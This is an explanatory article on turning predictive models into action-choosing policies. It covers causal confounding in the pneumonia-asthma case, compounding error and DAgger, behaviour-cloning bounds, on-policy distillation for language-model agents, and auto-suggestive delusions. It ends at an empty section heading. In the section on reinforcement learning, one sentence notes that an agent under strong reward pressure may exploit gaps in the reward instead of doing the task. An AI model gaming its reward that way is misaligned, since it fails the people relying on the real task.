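# Using a predictive model to choose actions: why its behaviour shifts and how training can reduce the shift

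## How a predictor becomes a chooser of actions

A predictive model, or predictor, gives probabilities for data it has not seen, such as the next word of a text, the next reading of a sensor, whether a patient will survive, or what an expert will do next. It learns from records of cases with known outcomes. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation. Its quality depends on what happens when somebody follows it.

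Predictors are easier to build than policies because records are plentiful and each one includes the right answer, whereas trying out actions takes time and money and, in a hospital, may endanger lives. Engineers therefore often train a predictor first and then turn it into a policy. But a predictor's test score measures its performance on records in which somebody else chose the actions. When its own outputs are used to choose actions, it works under different conditions from those in training. This difference is called context shift, and a model that predicted very well before it can still choose badly afterwards.

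### Four ways to get choices out of predictions

The simplest way to choose actions with a predictive model is to predict what an expert would do and then do it. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard version, behaviour cloning, which collects pairs of situations and expert actions and trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each situation. The training doesn't take the outcomes of those actions into account, so the policy learns the expert's mistakes along with the skill.

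A predictor trained on whole histories, endings included, can answer a more ambitious question: given that this history ended in success, which action came next? Taking that action is goal conditioning. Write s for the situation and a for the action. By Bayes' rule,

P(a | s, success) = P(success | s, a) × P(a | s) / P(success | s).

An action can therefore score highly either because success tends to follow it or just because it was common in the records. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) examines policies of this type, using a reward to represent success, and finds that they may not be the policies most likely to reach the goal.

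Alternatively, the predictor forecasts the outcome of each candidate action, and a separate step picks the action with the best predicted outcome. *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (Schulam and Saria, 2017) gives the example of a marketer who wants to know the click-through rate under each of two advertisements. Unlike copying experts, comparing predicted outcomes can find actions better than any the experts took, but it relies heavily on forecasts for actions that people rarely or never took.

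A predictor can also act as a guardrail. Another system proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability of harm, and the action goes ahead only if the estimate is below a set threshold. The predictor's errors therefore help determine which actions are taken.

### Seeing an action taken and imposing it

One well-studied form of context shift is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. A policy can cause this shift itself, because its actions affect which situations it meets next. A small mistake may lead to a situation the expert never encountered. The right action there hasn't changed, but the model has few examples of it.

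A second difficulty remains even with unlimited data: the probability of an outcome can depend on whether an action was observed or imposed. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013; originally 1994) illustrates this with a barometer. A low reading is evidence of an approaching storm, but forcing the needle to the same value gives no information about the weather. Ordinary conditional probability treats the two events alike, so Pearl gives them separate notation. The observational prediction P(y | a) is the probability of outcome y given that action a was observed. The interventional prediction P(y | do(a)) is the probability of y if somebody imposes a from outside.

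In Pearl's account, every variable has its own mechanism, a function of its direct causes and noise, and the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor per mechanism. An intervention overrides one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged, which deletes one factor from the product. In the barometer example, this is the factor linking the needle to air pressure. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof for the simplest case, in which a common cause U influences both X and Y and there is no arrow from X to Y. Forcing X to 0 or 1 does not change the probabilities for Y. Observing X changes what one should believe about U, and through U about Y.

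Hospital records often have this shape. Let u stand for something the doctor knew when choosing the treatment, which also bears on the outcome and which the records omit. If s and u together cover everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, then

P(y | a, s) = Σ_u P(y | a, s, u) × P(u | a, s)

P(y | do(a), s) = Σ_u P(y | a, s, u) × P(u | s).

Only the last factor differs, because the observational prediction averages over the kind of patient who used to receive treatment a, while the interventional prediction averages over everyone in situation s. Schulam and Saria set out two assumptions under which the predictions agree. The recorded outcome must be the one that the recorded action produces (consistency), and the features must include every variable that influenced both action and outcome (no unmeasured confounders). They also point out that no statistical test on the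 records can confirm such assumptions. A developer therefore needs outside knowledge of how people made the decisions.

### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s project in which several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. The team still decided not to use the network on patients, because a less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The team reasoned that the network must have learned this too, and might have learned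 other patterns they didn't know about.

The rule was accurate for the patients in the records, since those with asthma died less often than average. They usually went straight to intensive care, and according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors thought the aggressive treatment there was the probable cause. The doctors added that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble earlier and get to a doctor sooner. Two decades after the rule was found, Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on data from 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died, and it learned the same pattern. It also predicted lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for similar reasons.

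To illustrate the error, suppose 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma. Half have severe pneumonia and half have mild pneumonia. The doctors can tell how severe each case is, but the records don't include this. The doctors send most of the 1,000 to intensive care and the rest home.

| Severity (unrecorded) | Care | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Intensive | 450 | 36 | 8% |
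| Severe | Home | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Mild | Intensive | 350 | 7 | 2% |
| Mild | Home | 150 | 6 | 4% |

*Illustrative figures, not data from the study.*

In all, 69 of the 1,000 asthma patients die, or 6.9%. Suppose the death rate among patients without asthma is 11%. A model whose only input is whether a patient has asthma will predict 6.9% for those with it and 11% for those without, and both predictions are correct. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk under 8%, all 1,000 asthma patients go home and 220 of them die (40% of the severe half and 4% of the mild half).

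A model told which care each patient received can still underestimate the risk of sending every asthma patient home. Of the 200 patients whom doctors sent home, 26 died, so P(death | home) is 13%. If all the asthma patients were sent home, the death rate, P(death | do(home)), would be 22%. The rates differ because doctors mostly sent mild cases home, so only a quarter of that group was severe, compared with half of all the asthma patients.

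The same table gives quite different results depending on how one uses it to choose a treatment. A clone of the doctors would favour intensive care because 80% of these patients received it, so cloning would do no harm here. Conditioning on survival raises that share only to 81%, which reflects the doctors' habits more than the treatment's benefit. Observed death rates also favour intensive care, at 5.4% against 13% for home care, but they understate its advantage. The rates would be 5% if everyone received intensive care and 22% if everyone were sent home. A guardrail that blocks any option with a risk of death above 15% would allow home care because its observed death rate is 13%.

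The real records were worse than the invented ones because they covered only patients in hospital. The project had assumed that a patient with a low risk of death in hospital would also have a low risk at home, as van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues explain in *The risks of risk assessment* (2024). According to *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019), estimating what happens under a baseline treatment requires that each case had some chance of receiving it. The hospital records did not meet this condition, and reweighting them cannot make up for the patients they leave out.

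Van Geloven and colleagues show that such mistakes are easy to make with current medical models. One model, built on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, predicts an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years for one woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication. Changing the medication input to "no" lowers her predicted risk to 8%. Earlier high blood pressure probably led to both the prescription and the higher risk, so the difference is not a reason for her to stop taking the medication. Van Geloven and colleagues also cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on a heart-lung bypass machine. All 58 used only patients who had received the therapy, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

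The original pneumonia model is still sound for some uses. In slides for a talk at Banff, Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for health insurers, but one that needs repair before anybody uses it to decide on treatment. Insurers need to know how many patients will die under the care they are going to get, whereas a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what will happen if that care changes.

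Caruana and colleagues repaired their model by hand. Its form is readable, so an expert can delete the asthma term or reverse its sign, which works for errors an expert notices. Schulam and Saria argue for changing the training objective instead, so that the model predicts the outcome under each possible action and the training accounts for how people chose actions in the past. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, look for predictions that stay valid when the policy changes. They note that if the records had shown who went to intensive care, a model using both asthma and intensive care would have stayed valid under a new admission policy. This holds in their causal diagram, where asthma drives admission. If unrecorded severity also played a role, as in the table, the prediction would shift again. Their stable models limit how bad the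 worst case can be, but unstable ones can do better on average.

When part of the process is known to vary, training can sometimes leave it out. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) describes a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers at rates that differ between hospitals, and the records omit smoking. The paper's method predicts as if someone had set each patient's aspirin use from outside, which keeps the effect of aspirin on pain but drops the link from smoking to the prescription. The method needs a correct causal diagram, and when some variables are hidden, the required quantity can't always be computed from the data. Randomised trials avoid the problem because they assign treatment at random, but van Geloven and colleagues warn that trials tend to be small and to exclude many kinds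 of patient.

### Other things that change

In the asthma case, a doctor's decision to send someone home suggested that the illness was mild, but it is a mistake to infer this when a computer rule makes the decision. A system that generates its own actions can make the same mistake about itself, treating its last action as evidence of facts it never observed. This error is known as an auto-suggestive delusion.

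Covariate shift gives the model unfamiliar inputs, and these can accumulate when one action leads to the next. Choosing the action with the highest predicted value causes a separate problem, because among many candidates that action is likely to be one whose value the model overestimates. This is called model exploitation, and it can do damage even when the model's errors average out to zero across the records. Acting on a forecast can also alter the outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that withholds radiotherapy from patients with a poor predicted survival. These are the patients who would have benefited most from it, and their deaths make the model look accurate.

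The last change concerns what the model has learned internally. A model trained on human writing may learn a distinction such as "harmful" or "true" and use it well when describing what people do. Good predictions alone do not show whether it applies the distinction the same way when choosing its own actions, so this has to be tested by experiment.

### Language models with control added

Today's language-model agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks, are largely built in the same order. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as predictors that engineers first train on text and then add control to. The model produces text, and engineers build a runtime around it, which is ordinary software that writes the prompts, stores memory, sets permissions and decides when to stop or retry. In a typical loop, the runtime gives the model a goal and a list of tools,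 and the model writes a line of reasoning and a request to use one of the tools. The runtime executes the request, so text the model predicted can trigger a web search or delete a file. The runtime then adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

Using a predictive model to choose actions works as well as it does because people wrote much of the training text while doing tasks. Code, instructions and corrections contain the results of much trial and error that the model would otherwise have to repeat. But the text records what happened when other people acted, using other tools. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* argues that a model trained this way may describe a plan fluently but judge poorly whether it can carry the plan out or recover when a step fails. Its behaviour can also change with the format of the prompt or the way the runtime stores memory, even when the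 task is the same.

Developers train current agents with reinforcement learning as well as text prediction. Reinforcement learning rewards sequences of actions that lead to good results. It supplies on-policy data, meaning data gathered while the model's own policy chooses the actions, and so exposes the model to the consequences of its own choices, which text alone cannot do. The model, rather than the runtime, then decides which tool to use or when to stop. Reinforcement learning also ties the model less closely to how humans do things, and an agent under strong pressure to score well may learn to exploit gaps in the reward instead of doing the task.

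## Small errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

Once a cloned policy's mistake has caused covariate shift, the policy is more likely to err again, and the second error may take it further from the expert's path. Researchers call this compounding error.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give two examples from video games. In the first, a simple controller learned to steer a racing kart by copying a human driver on a track with no barriers. Recording more laps did not reduce how often the kart fell off, because the driver's laps were nearly all alike and showed little about how to get back from the edge. In the second, a policy learned to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The policy sometimes got stuck against an obstacle because the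 planner had never been in that position.

### Growth with the square of the horizon

Let T be the horizon, the number of steps in the task. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert visits. A test on held-out demonstrations would measure this error rate.

Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step as long as it is still on the expert's path, and that after its first error every later step is wrong too. The probability that it has left the path by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)^t, which is at most tε. Adding this up over all the steps gives

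expected errors ≤ ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the policy would make an average of 0.1 errors per run if somebody kept returning it to the expert's path. If the first error instead leads to an error at every later step, the expected number is about 5. For a task of 1,000 steps, the two figures are 1 and about 368. In the second case, the expected number grows with the square of T only while Tε is small, because a policy can't make more than T errors in T steps.

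Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the general result. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost of a run, then

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

This is about twice the sum above because ε is an average, and the errors may all fall at the start. A policy that errs on the first step in 10% of runs, and nowhere else on the expert's path, also has an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps. If each early error leads to errors on every later step, the expected number of errors per run is 10, which equals T²ε.

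The bound describes the worst case. A driver who drifts a little and then corrects the wheel loses almost nothing, and if a policy can recover in the same way, its total error grows in proportion to T. The demonstrations therefore need to show how to recover, but an expert who rarely makes mistakes provides few examples of this.

### Asking the expert about the learner's situations

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed to supply the missing examples. It works in rounds:

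1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the recorded situations and actions.
2. That policy performs the task and makes its own mistakes.
3. The expert looks at every situation the policy reached and gives the action it would have taken there.
4. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps whichever policy does best in validation.

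In the early rounds, the expert can also take some of the actions, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, a poor first policy may fill the dataset with situations that a better policy would never reach.

The guarantee depends on how much a single mistake costs. Let u be the largest increase in total cost from taking one wrong action and then letting the expert finish the run. Now replace the expert with the policy one step at a time. Each replacement adds at most u times the probability that the two disagree at that step, in the situations the policy itself reaches. After T replacements the added cost is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the policy's own situations. For DAgger, Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds at least one of the trained policies satisfies

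J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + a constant,

where ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected in N rounds. If a mistake costs at most 2 and ε_N is 0.001, the middle term for 100 steps is 0.2.

When a mistake cannot be corrected, such as driving off a cliff, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. The learner must also do well in a wider range of situations than those on the expert's path, so ε_N may be higher than the error rate on that path, especially for a simple model. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep network training does not generally satisfy.

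In the kart game, DAgger's policy never fell off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. An earlier method, which randomly mixed the policies from different rounds, still led to about two falls per lap after 20 rounds. But each lap gave about 1,000 data points, so a person had to provide about 15,000 steering labels over DAgger's 15 rounds. The Mario experiment used 5,000 data points a round for 20 rounds, which was practical because the expert was a program with full access to the game's internal state. DAgger also has to let an unfinished policy act, which is much harder to justify on a road or in a hospital than in a game.

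### When plain copying is enough

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument for paying these costs. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that it is often too pessimistic. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. Language models train on text with the same loss. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, and the learner chooses from a finite set of |Π| policies that includes the expert's. With n demonstrations, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

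8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The horizon doesn't appear.

The proof treats each run as a whole. The policy and the expert face the same situations until they first disagree, so the probability that they disagree somewhere in a run is the same whichever of them is acting. A run loses nothing if they never disagree and at most R if they do. Ross and Bagnell start from an error rate per step and multiply it by T to bound the probability that a run contains an error. Foster and colleagues bound that probability directly. Training with the logarithmic loss fits the probabilities of whole runs, so the probability of any disagreement shrinks in proportion to 1/n, however long the runs are. If every step carries its own reward, R grows with T and the bound on the shortfall is linear in T, whereas Ross and Bagnell's bound is quadratic.

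They also prove that, under these assumptions, no method that queries the expert during training can do better in every case. The policy must, however, use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, or |Π| grows with the horizon. If the expert's choices are partly random and every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T². If no policy in the learner's set matches the expert, the dependence on the horizon may return, depending on how one measures the mismatch. Foster and colleagues also construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to copy but any mistake is easy to repair at the second step. DAgger learns the repair quickly, while cloning has to learn the difficult first action.

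Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with their theory. They cloned experts at a simulated walking task and an Atari game, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps, and the shortfall did not grow significantly with the horizon. It did grow when a small transformer had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert needing a more complex network for longer sequences. Human writing fits the theory's assumptions less well than any of these tasks, because writers vary in what they say next and probably no setting of a model's parameters reproduces them exactly.

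The argument above gives no useful bound for robots, because their actions are continuous quantities. If the expert turns a wheel by 3.20 degrees and the copy turns it by 3.21, that counts as a disagreement, and one will occur at practically every step. The probability of a run without any disagreement is then close to zero. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. They construct a family of tasks in which the error in use over T steps is at least 1.05^T times the error on the expert's data, up to constants and a cap. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

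Surprisingly, these systems are stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance dies away without any control. But the demonstrations fit two possible systems, each with its own expert, and the learner can't tell which one it is in. Copying the expert of one system destabilises the other. Applying no control would be safe in both, but it would imitate neither expert. In a simulation of such a system, random control signals and no control both gave larger errors than the cloned policies at first, but did better in the end because their errors did not accumulate.

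The theorem applies to any method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a smooth policy that chooses one action at a time from the current situation, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. Relaxing those restrictions can help. One way is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions in a row before observing the situation again. Chunks of four or eight actions reduced the error in the simulation. Another is to collect demonstrations that cover a wider range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies, on the grounds that changing the learning procedure alone cannot avoid the exponential growth. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that bad cases exist, but their result gives little indication of how common they are. In Foster and colleagues' walking task, which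 also has continuous actions, cloning performed well at every horizon they tried.

### Language models reading their own text

A language model has the same problem when it generates text. During training on human text, it predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from earlier tokens that a person wrote, but when it generates an answer, it predicts from its own earlier tokens. This mismatch is called exposure bias. An early mistake in a long calculation can lead the model into an unfamiliar situation, as drifting towards the edge does for the kart.

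In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' mistakes lead to more mistakes on long tasks. They gave models the plan and all the required knowledge, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Models made more mistakes when the context already contained their own earlier mistakes, and the length of the context did not fully explain this. Larger models showed the effect too. Letting the models reason before answering reduced it.

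The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. If a task fails at the first error and the error rate is constant, a model with a 1% error rate per step has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps. At 0.1%, that rises to about 693 steps. The effect Sinha and colleagues found means the rate isn't constant, so a test on single steps can overstate how far a model will get.

On-policy distillation carries DAgger's idea over to text. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher, usually a stronger model, reads it and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In the notation of *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the student minimises

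L = E[ (1/N) Σ_i D(π_T(· | Q, y_<i), π_S(· | Q, y_<i)) ],

where Q is a question, y is an answer of N tokens sampled from the student, y_<i is the part of it before position i, and D measures the difference between the teacher's probabilities π_T and the student's π_S. In ordinary distillation y comes from the teacher, and the student never sees what the teacher would do after one of the student's own mistakes.

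A common choice for D is the reverse KL divergence, the average of log(π_S/π_T) over what the student writes. If the student gives a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 0.1%, the logarithm is 5.3, a heavy penalty. But the student gets hardly any penalty for never trying a good continuation. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the result as mode-seeking, meaning that the student settles on some of the teacher's ways of answering and may ignore the rest.

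Developers usually apply the method after the main training on text, but it can start earlier. In *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026), the student continues passages from the training corpus for up to 512 tokens, and the teacher scores the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) considers teachers that are available only through a service that returns text without probabilities. The feedback on the student's answers then has to come from comparing them with the teacher's answers.

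A laboratory training its strongest model may have no better model to use as a teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes using a copy of the student as the teacher and giving that copy extra information, such as a worked solution or feedback on the attempt. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions without the extra information.

A teacher's preferred next step may be wrong for the student. A strong teacher might begin a difficult proof that the student cannot finish, when a longer but easier one would have worked. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) points out that one common form of distillation reinforces the teacher's actions whether or not they improve the student's final result. It proposes weighting each action by its estimated effect on the student's later reward.

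### Measurements on software agents

Software repair is a good setting for studying this drift because a run can take 80 turns and the repair can be checked with the project's own tests. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how far cloned agents drift from their expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers ran each model 50 times on ten problems, converted the history at each turn into a vector, and compared the agents' vectors with the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. Random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed close together. This shows that the agents reach different situations from the expert, but it does not by itself show that they perform worse there.

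One remedy is to have the student start a task and the expert take over at a random turn within the first 30. The student then trains only on the expert's part of the successful runs. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug, and the expert then found and fixed it. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved 39.0% after training on 961 of these mixed runs and 961 full expert runs, compared with 36.0% after training on 3,000 full expert runs.

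When Lauffer and colleagues included the student's own actions as examples to copy, the best model's score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, almost back to the 31.2% it had started from, even though every run in the data had passed its tests. Some of the benefit of on-policy data therefore depends on who supplies the answers. It is useful to train the student on situations its mistakes lead to, but harmful to train it to repeat those mistakes.

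*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) follows the original algorithm more closely. Student and teacher alternate at random within a run, and the teacher's share of turns shrinks over training. The teacher gives its preferred action at every turn, even when the student is acting. The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters and the teacher had 30 billion. The table gives the share of tasks solved, out of 466 from SWE-bench Verified.

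| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

With the smaller student, DAgger leads on-policy distillation by about 18 tasks. The reinforcement learning runs used 293 training problems, while the other methods used 2,338, so their low scores are weak evidence of how well reinforcement learning works in general.

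Li and colleagues also measured the compounding of errors more directly. They let the 4B student act and calculated the reverse KL divergence from the teacher on the text the student produced. Under cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training on teacher runs continued. The later demonstrations were making the student less like its teacher in the situations the student reached. With DAgger, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

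On-policy distillation had trouble early in training, when a weak student seldom gets far enough into a task for the teacher's feedback to be useful. After about 3,000 training examples, the student solved 13% of a 100-task sample, compared with 20% for DAgger, where the teacher's turns had kept the early runs on course. DAgger also needs only the teacher's text, so it works with models whose probabilities are unavailable. As in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's work with the kart, it still requires an expert's answer for every situation the learner reaches, but here the expert is another model.

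## When a model takes its own actions as evidence

An auto-suggestive delusion can occur even in a model that predicts its training data perfectly, whereas compounding error starts with a wrong prediction. The delusion occurs because the expert knew a fact that the records leave out. The expert acted on that fact, so each recorded action is evidence about it, and a good predictor learns to infer the fact from the action. When the model generates the action itself, the action is no longer evidence about the fact, but the model still makes the same inference. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) worked out the theory for sequence models, which include language models, extending a 2010 argument by Ortega and Braun.

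### A trader who always profits

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* gives the example of an expert who trades a stock, knowing from private information whether its price is about to rise or fall. The trader buys before a rise, sells before a fall, and profits every time. The records show the trades and the profits but not the private information. If rises and falls are equally common, a model trained on these records will correctly give buying and selling a probability of 50% each. Once the trader has bought, the model will correctly give a profit a probability of 100%.

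Now let the model trade by sampling an action from its own predictions, which amounts to tossing a coin. Suppose it buys. Buying brings a profit if the price rises and a loss if it falls, so

P(profit | buy) = 1 × P(rise | buy) + 0 × P(fall | buy) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

P(profit | do(buy)) = 1 × P(rise) + 0 × P(fall) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

The model has learned the first quantity. Whichever action it samples, it will predict that a profit is guaranteed, and it will be wrong half the time. If it then has to decide how much to borrow, it will borrow as much as someone with inside information would.

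The error can be dangerous when actions follow one another quickly. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes drivers who slow down after hearing a forecast of ice, even where the ice is invisible. A car trained on recordings of their driving that leave out the forecast could take its own high speed as a sign that the road is free of ice and keep going fast.

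### What should drop out of the calculation

Let θ be the hidden fact, and suppose it stays the same throughout a run. Let a_i and o_i be the action and the observation at step i, and let h_i be the history before that step. A predictor watching the expert should update its probabilities for θ by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a_1…a_t, o_1…o_t) ∝ P(θ) × Π_i [ P(a_i | θ, h_i) × P(o_i | θ, h_i, a_i) ].

The symbol ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1", and Π_i multiplies the terms for all the steps. If the model chose the actions without knowing θ, the correct update is

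P(θ | do(a_1…a_t), o_1…o_t) ∝ P(θ) × Π_i P(o_i | θ, h_i, a_i).

The factors P(a_i | θ, h_i), which measure how strongly each of the expert's choices supported θ, no longer appear. The actions are still in the remaining factors, because the evidence a result gives about θ depends on which action produced it. The model can therefore learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

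To choose the next action, the model averages the expert's choices over the possible values of θ:

P(a_{t+1} | do(a_1…a_t), o_1…o_t) = Σ_θ P(a_{t+1} | θ, h_{t+1}) × P(θ | do(a_1…a_t), o_1…o_t).

An equivalent method is to draw one value of θ at random from the current probabilities and act as the expert would if that value were true. This is Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying things out against using existing knowledge.

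Ortega and colleagues compare the two updates using five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The model doesn't know, so it starts by giving each machine a 20% probability of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 first. The table shows the probability it should then give to machine 3 being the best, and the probability it gives if it counts its own choice as evidence.

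| Result of the first play | Own choice counted as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 3 pays out | 82% | 43% |
| Machine 3 pays nothing | 33% | 8% |

*Calculated from the probabilities above.*

When machine 3 pays nothing, the model should lower its probability that machine 3 is the best, because that result is three times as likely if another machine is the best. But the expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if it is the best. If the model treats its own choice as the expert's, this factor of six outweighs the factor of three, so every play of machine 3 raises the model's probability that it is the best, whether or not it pays.

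Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method, in which machine 1 was the best choice. In one run with the mistaken update, the model played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times. In another it settled on machine 2, and in the third it found machine 1 early and stayed with it. With the correct update, the model tried several machines in every run and was mostly playing machine 1 by the end.

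Vuorio and colleagues expect the error to be small when outcomes give a lot of information about the hidden fact, because that information outweighs the mistaken inference from actions. The error is large when the expert acts predictably and outcomes are noisy, or when the hidden fact always affects what the expert does but only sometimes affects what happens next, as with a driver who slows down for the whole journey because of one icy bridge.

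Dropping the action factors is correct only if the fact was settled before the action. If the action determines the fact, the model should update on it. For example, a model writing a novel makes it true that a character is called Maxwell by writing so, and should treat the name as settled from then on. But a model that has just guessed that Maxwell wrote a particular research paper should not treat its guess as evidence that he did. The model's sentences may look alike in the two cases, so the developer or the training has to supply the causal order.

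### Why a better predictor has the same problem

More records of the trader would only confirm that every purchase led to a profit, and a larger model would fit that pattern more exactly. In both cases the model would correctly predict what happens when the trader buys, which is what it was trained to predict. Ortega and colleagues point out that even a dataset with every possible sequence of actions and observations would not help, because the hidden fact influenced the expert's actions in all of them.

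The problem disappears if the observations reveal the hidden fact. The forecast is then the same whether the action is observed or imposed, because the action adds no information about that fact. Many practical tasks may be close to this, which is one reason copying experts often works. Better sensors can therefore help where more records of the same kind cannot. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an example in which drones record highway driving from above. The drones don't record the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver reacts to, so a policy cloned from the data performs badly even if the driver was excellent.

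The problem is worse when the hidden fact is distributed differently in use than in the records. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the expert's data then cannot determine the right policy if the reward depends on that fact. In the trader's case, a model trained in years when prices mostly rose would learn to buy most of the time and would keep doing so in a falling market.

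### Counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues propose a training procedure that makes the model learn the correct update:

1. The developer draws a hidden fact at random and tells the expert, but not the model.
2. The model gives its probabilities for the expert's next action, then samples an action of its own from them.
3. The expert looks at the same history and says what it would do, and the logarithmic loss scores the model's probabilities against that action.
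4. The training program discards the expert's action and adds the model's own action to the history.
5. The model predicts the next observation, the environment produces it, and the same loss scores the prediction against what happened.

The error signal for actions is counterfactual because it comes from what the expert would have done but did not do in this run. Observations have a factual error signal, which comes from what really happened. Ordinary training on records uses factual signals for both.

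An appendix to *Shaking the foundations* explains why the procedure works. The model sampled all the actions in its training histories without access to the hidden fact, so those actions carry no information about it. To predict the expert's answers well, the model has to infer the fact from the observations, not from its own past actions. In the trader's case, the model's purchases would make a profit half the time in training, so its forecast would fall from 1 to ½. The argument assumes that the network can represent the correct probabilities. Training must also treat each sampled action as a fixed input and not adjust the network through it.

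The method needs an expert who knows the hidden fact and can give an answer in every history the model creates, including ones no expert would get into. Old records can't replace these answers. If the trader bought in one record and the model chooses to sell, that record doesn't show what happens after a sale. Switching to a record in which the trader sold would also change the market, because the trader sold only before a fall.

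The procedure closely resembles DAgger, which also uses an expert's answers about situations the learner itself reaches. DAgger becomes less useful as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, because it exists to correct errors in unfamiliar situations. But when a fact is hidden from the learner, the expert's answers remain necessary however good the learner's predictions are.

The comparison also suggests a limit of on-policy distillation for language models. A teacher that reads the student's text, but has no more information about the facts than the student, may accept a guess in that text as readily as the student does, and its feedback would then pass on the delusion. Distillation is closer to counterfactual teaching when the teacher has a worked solution, because the teacher then has information the student lacks.

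### Inferring the hidden fact from outcomes

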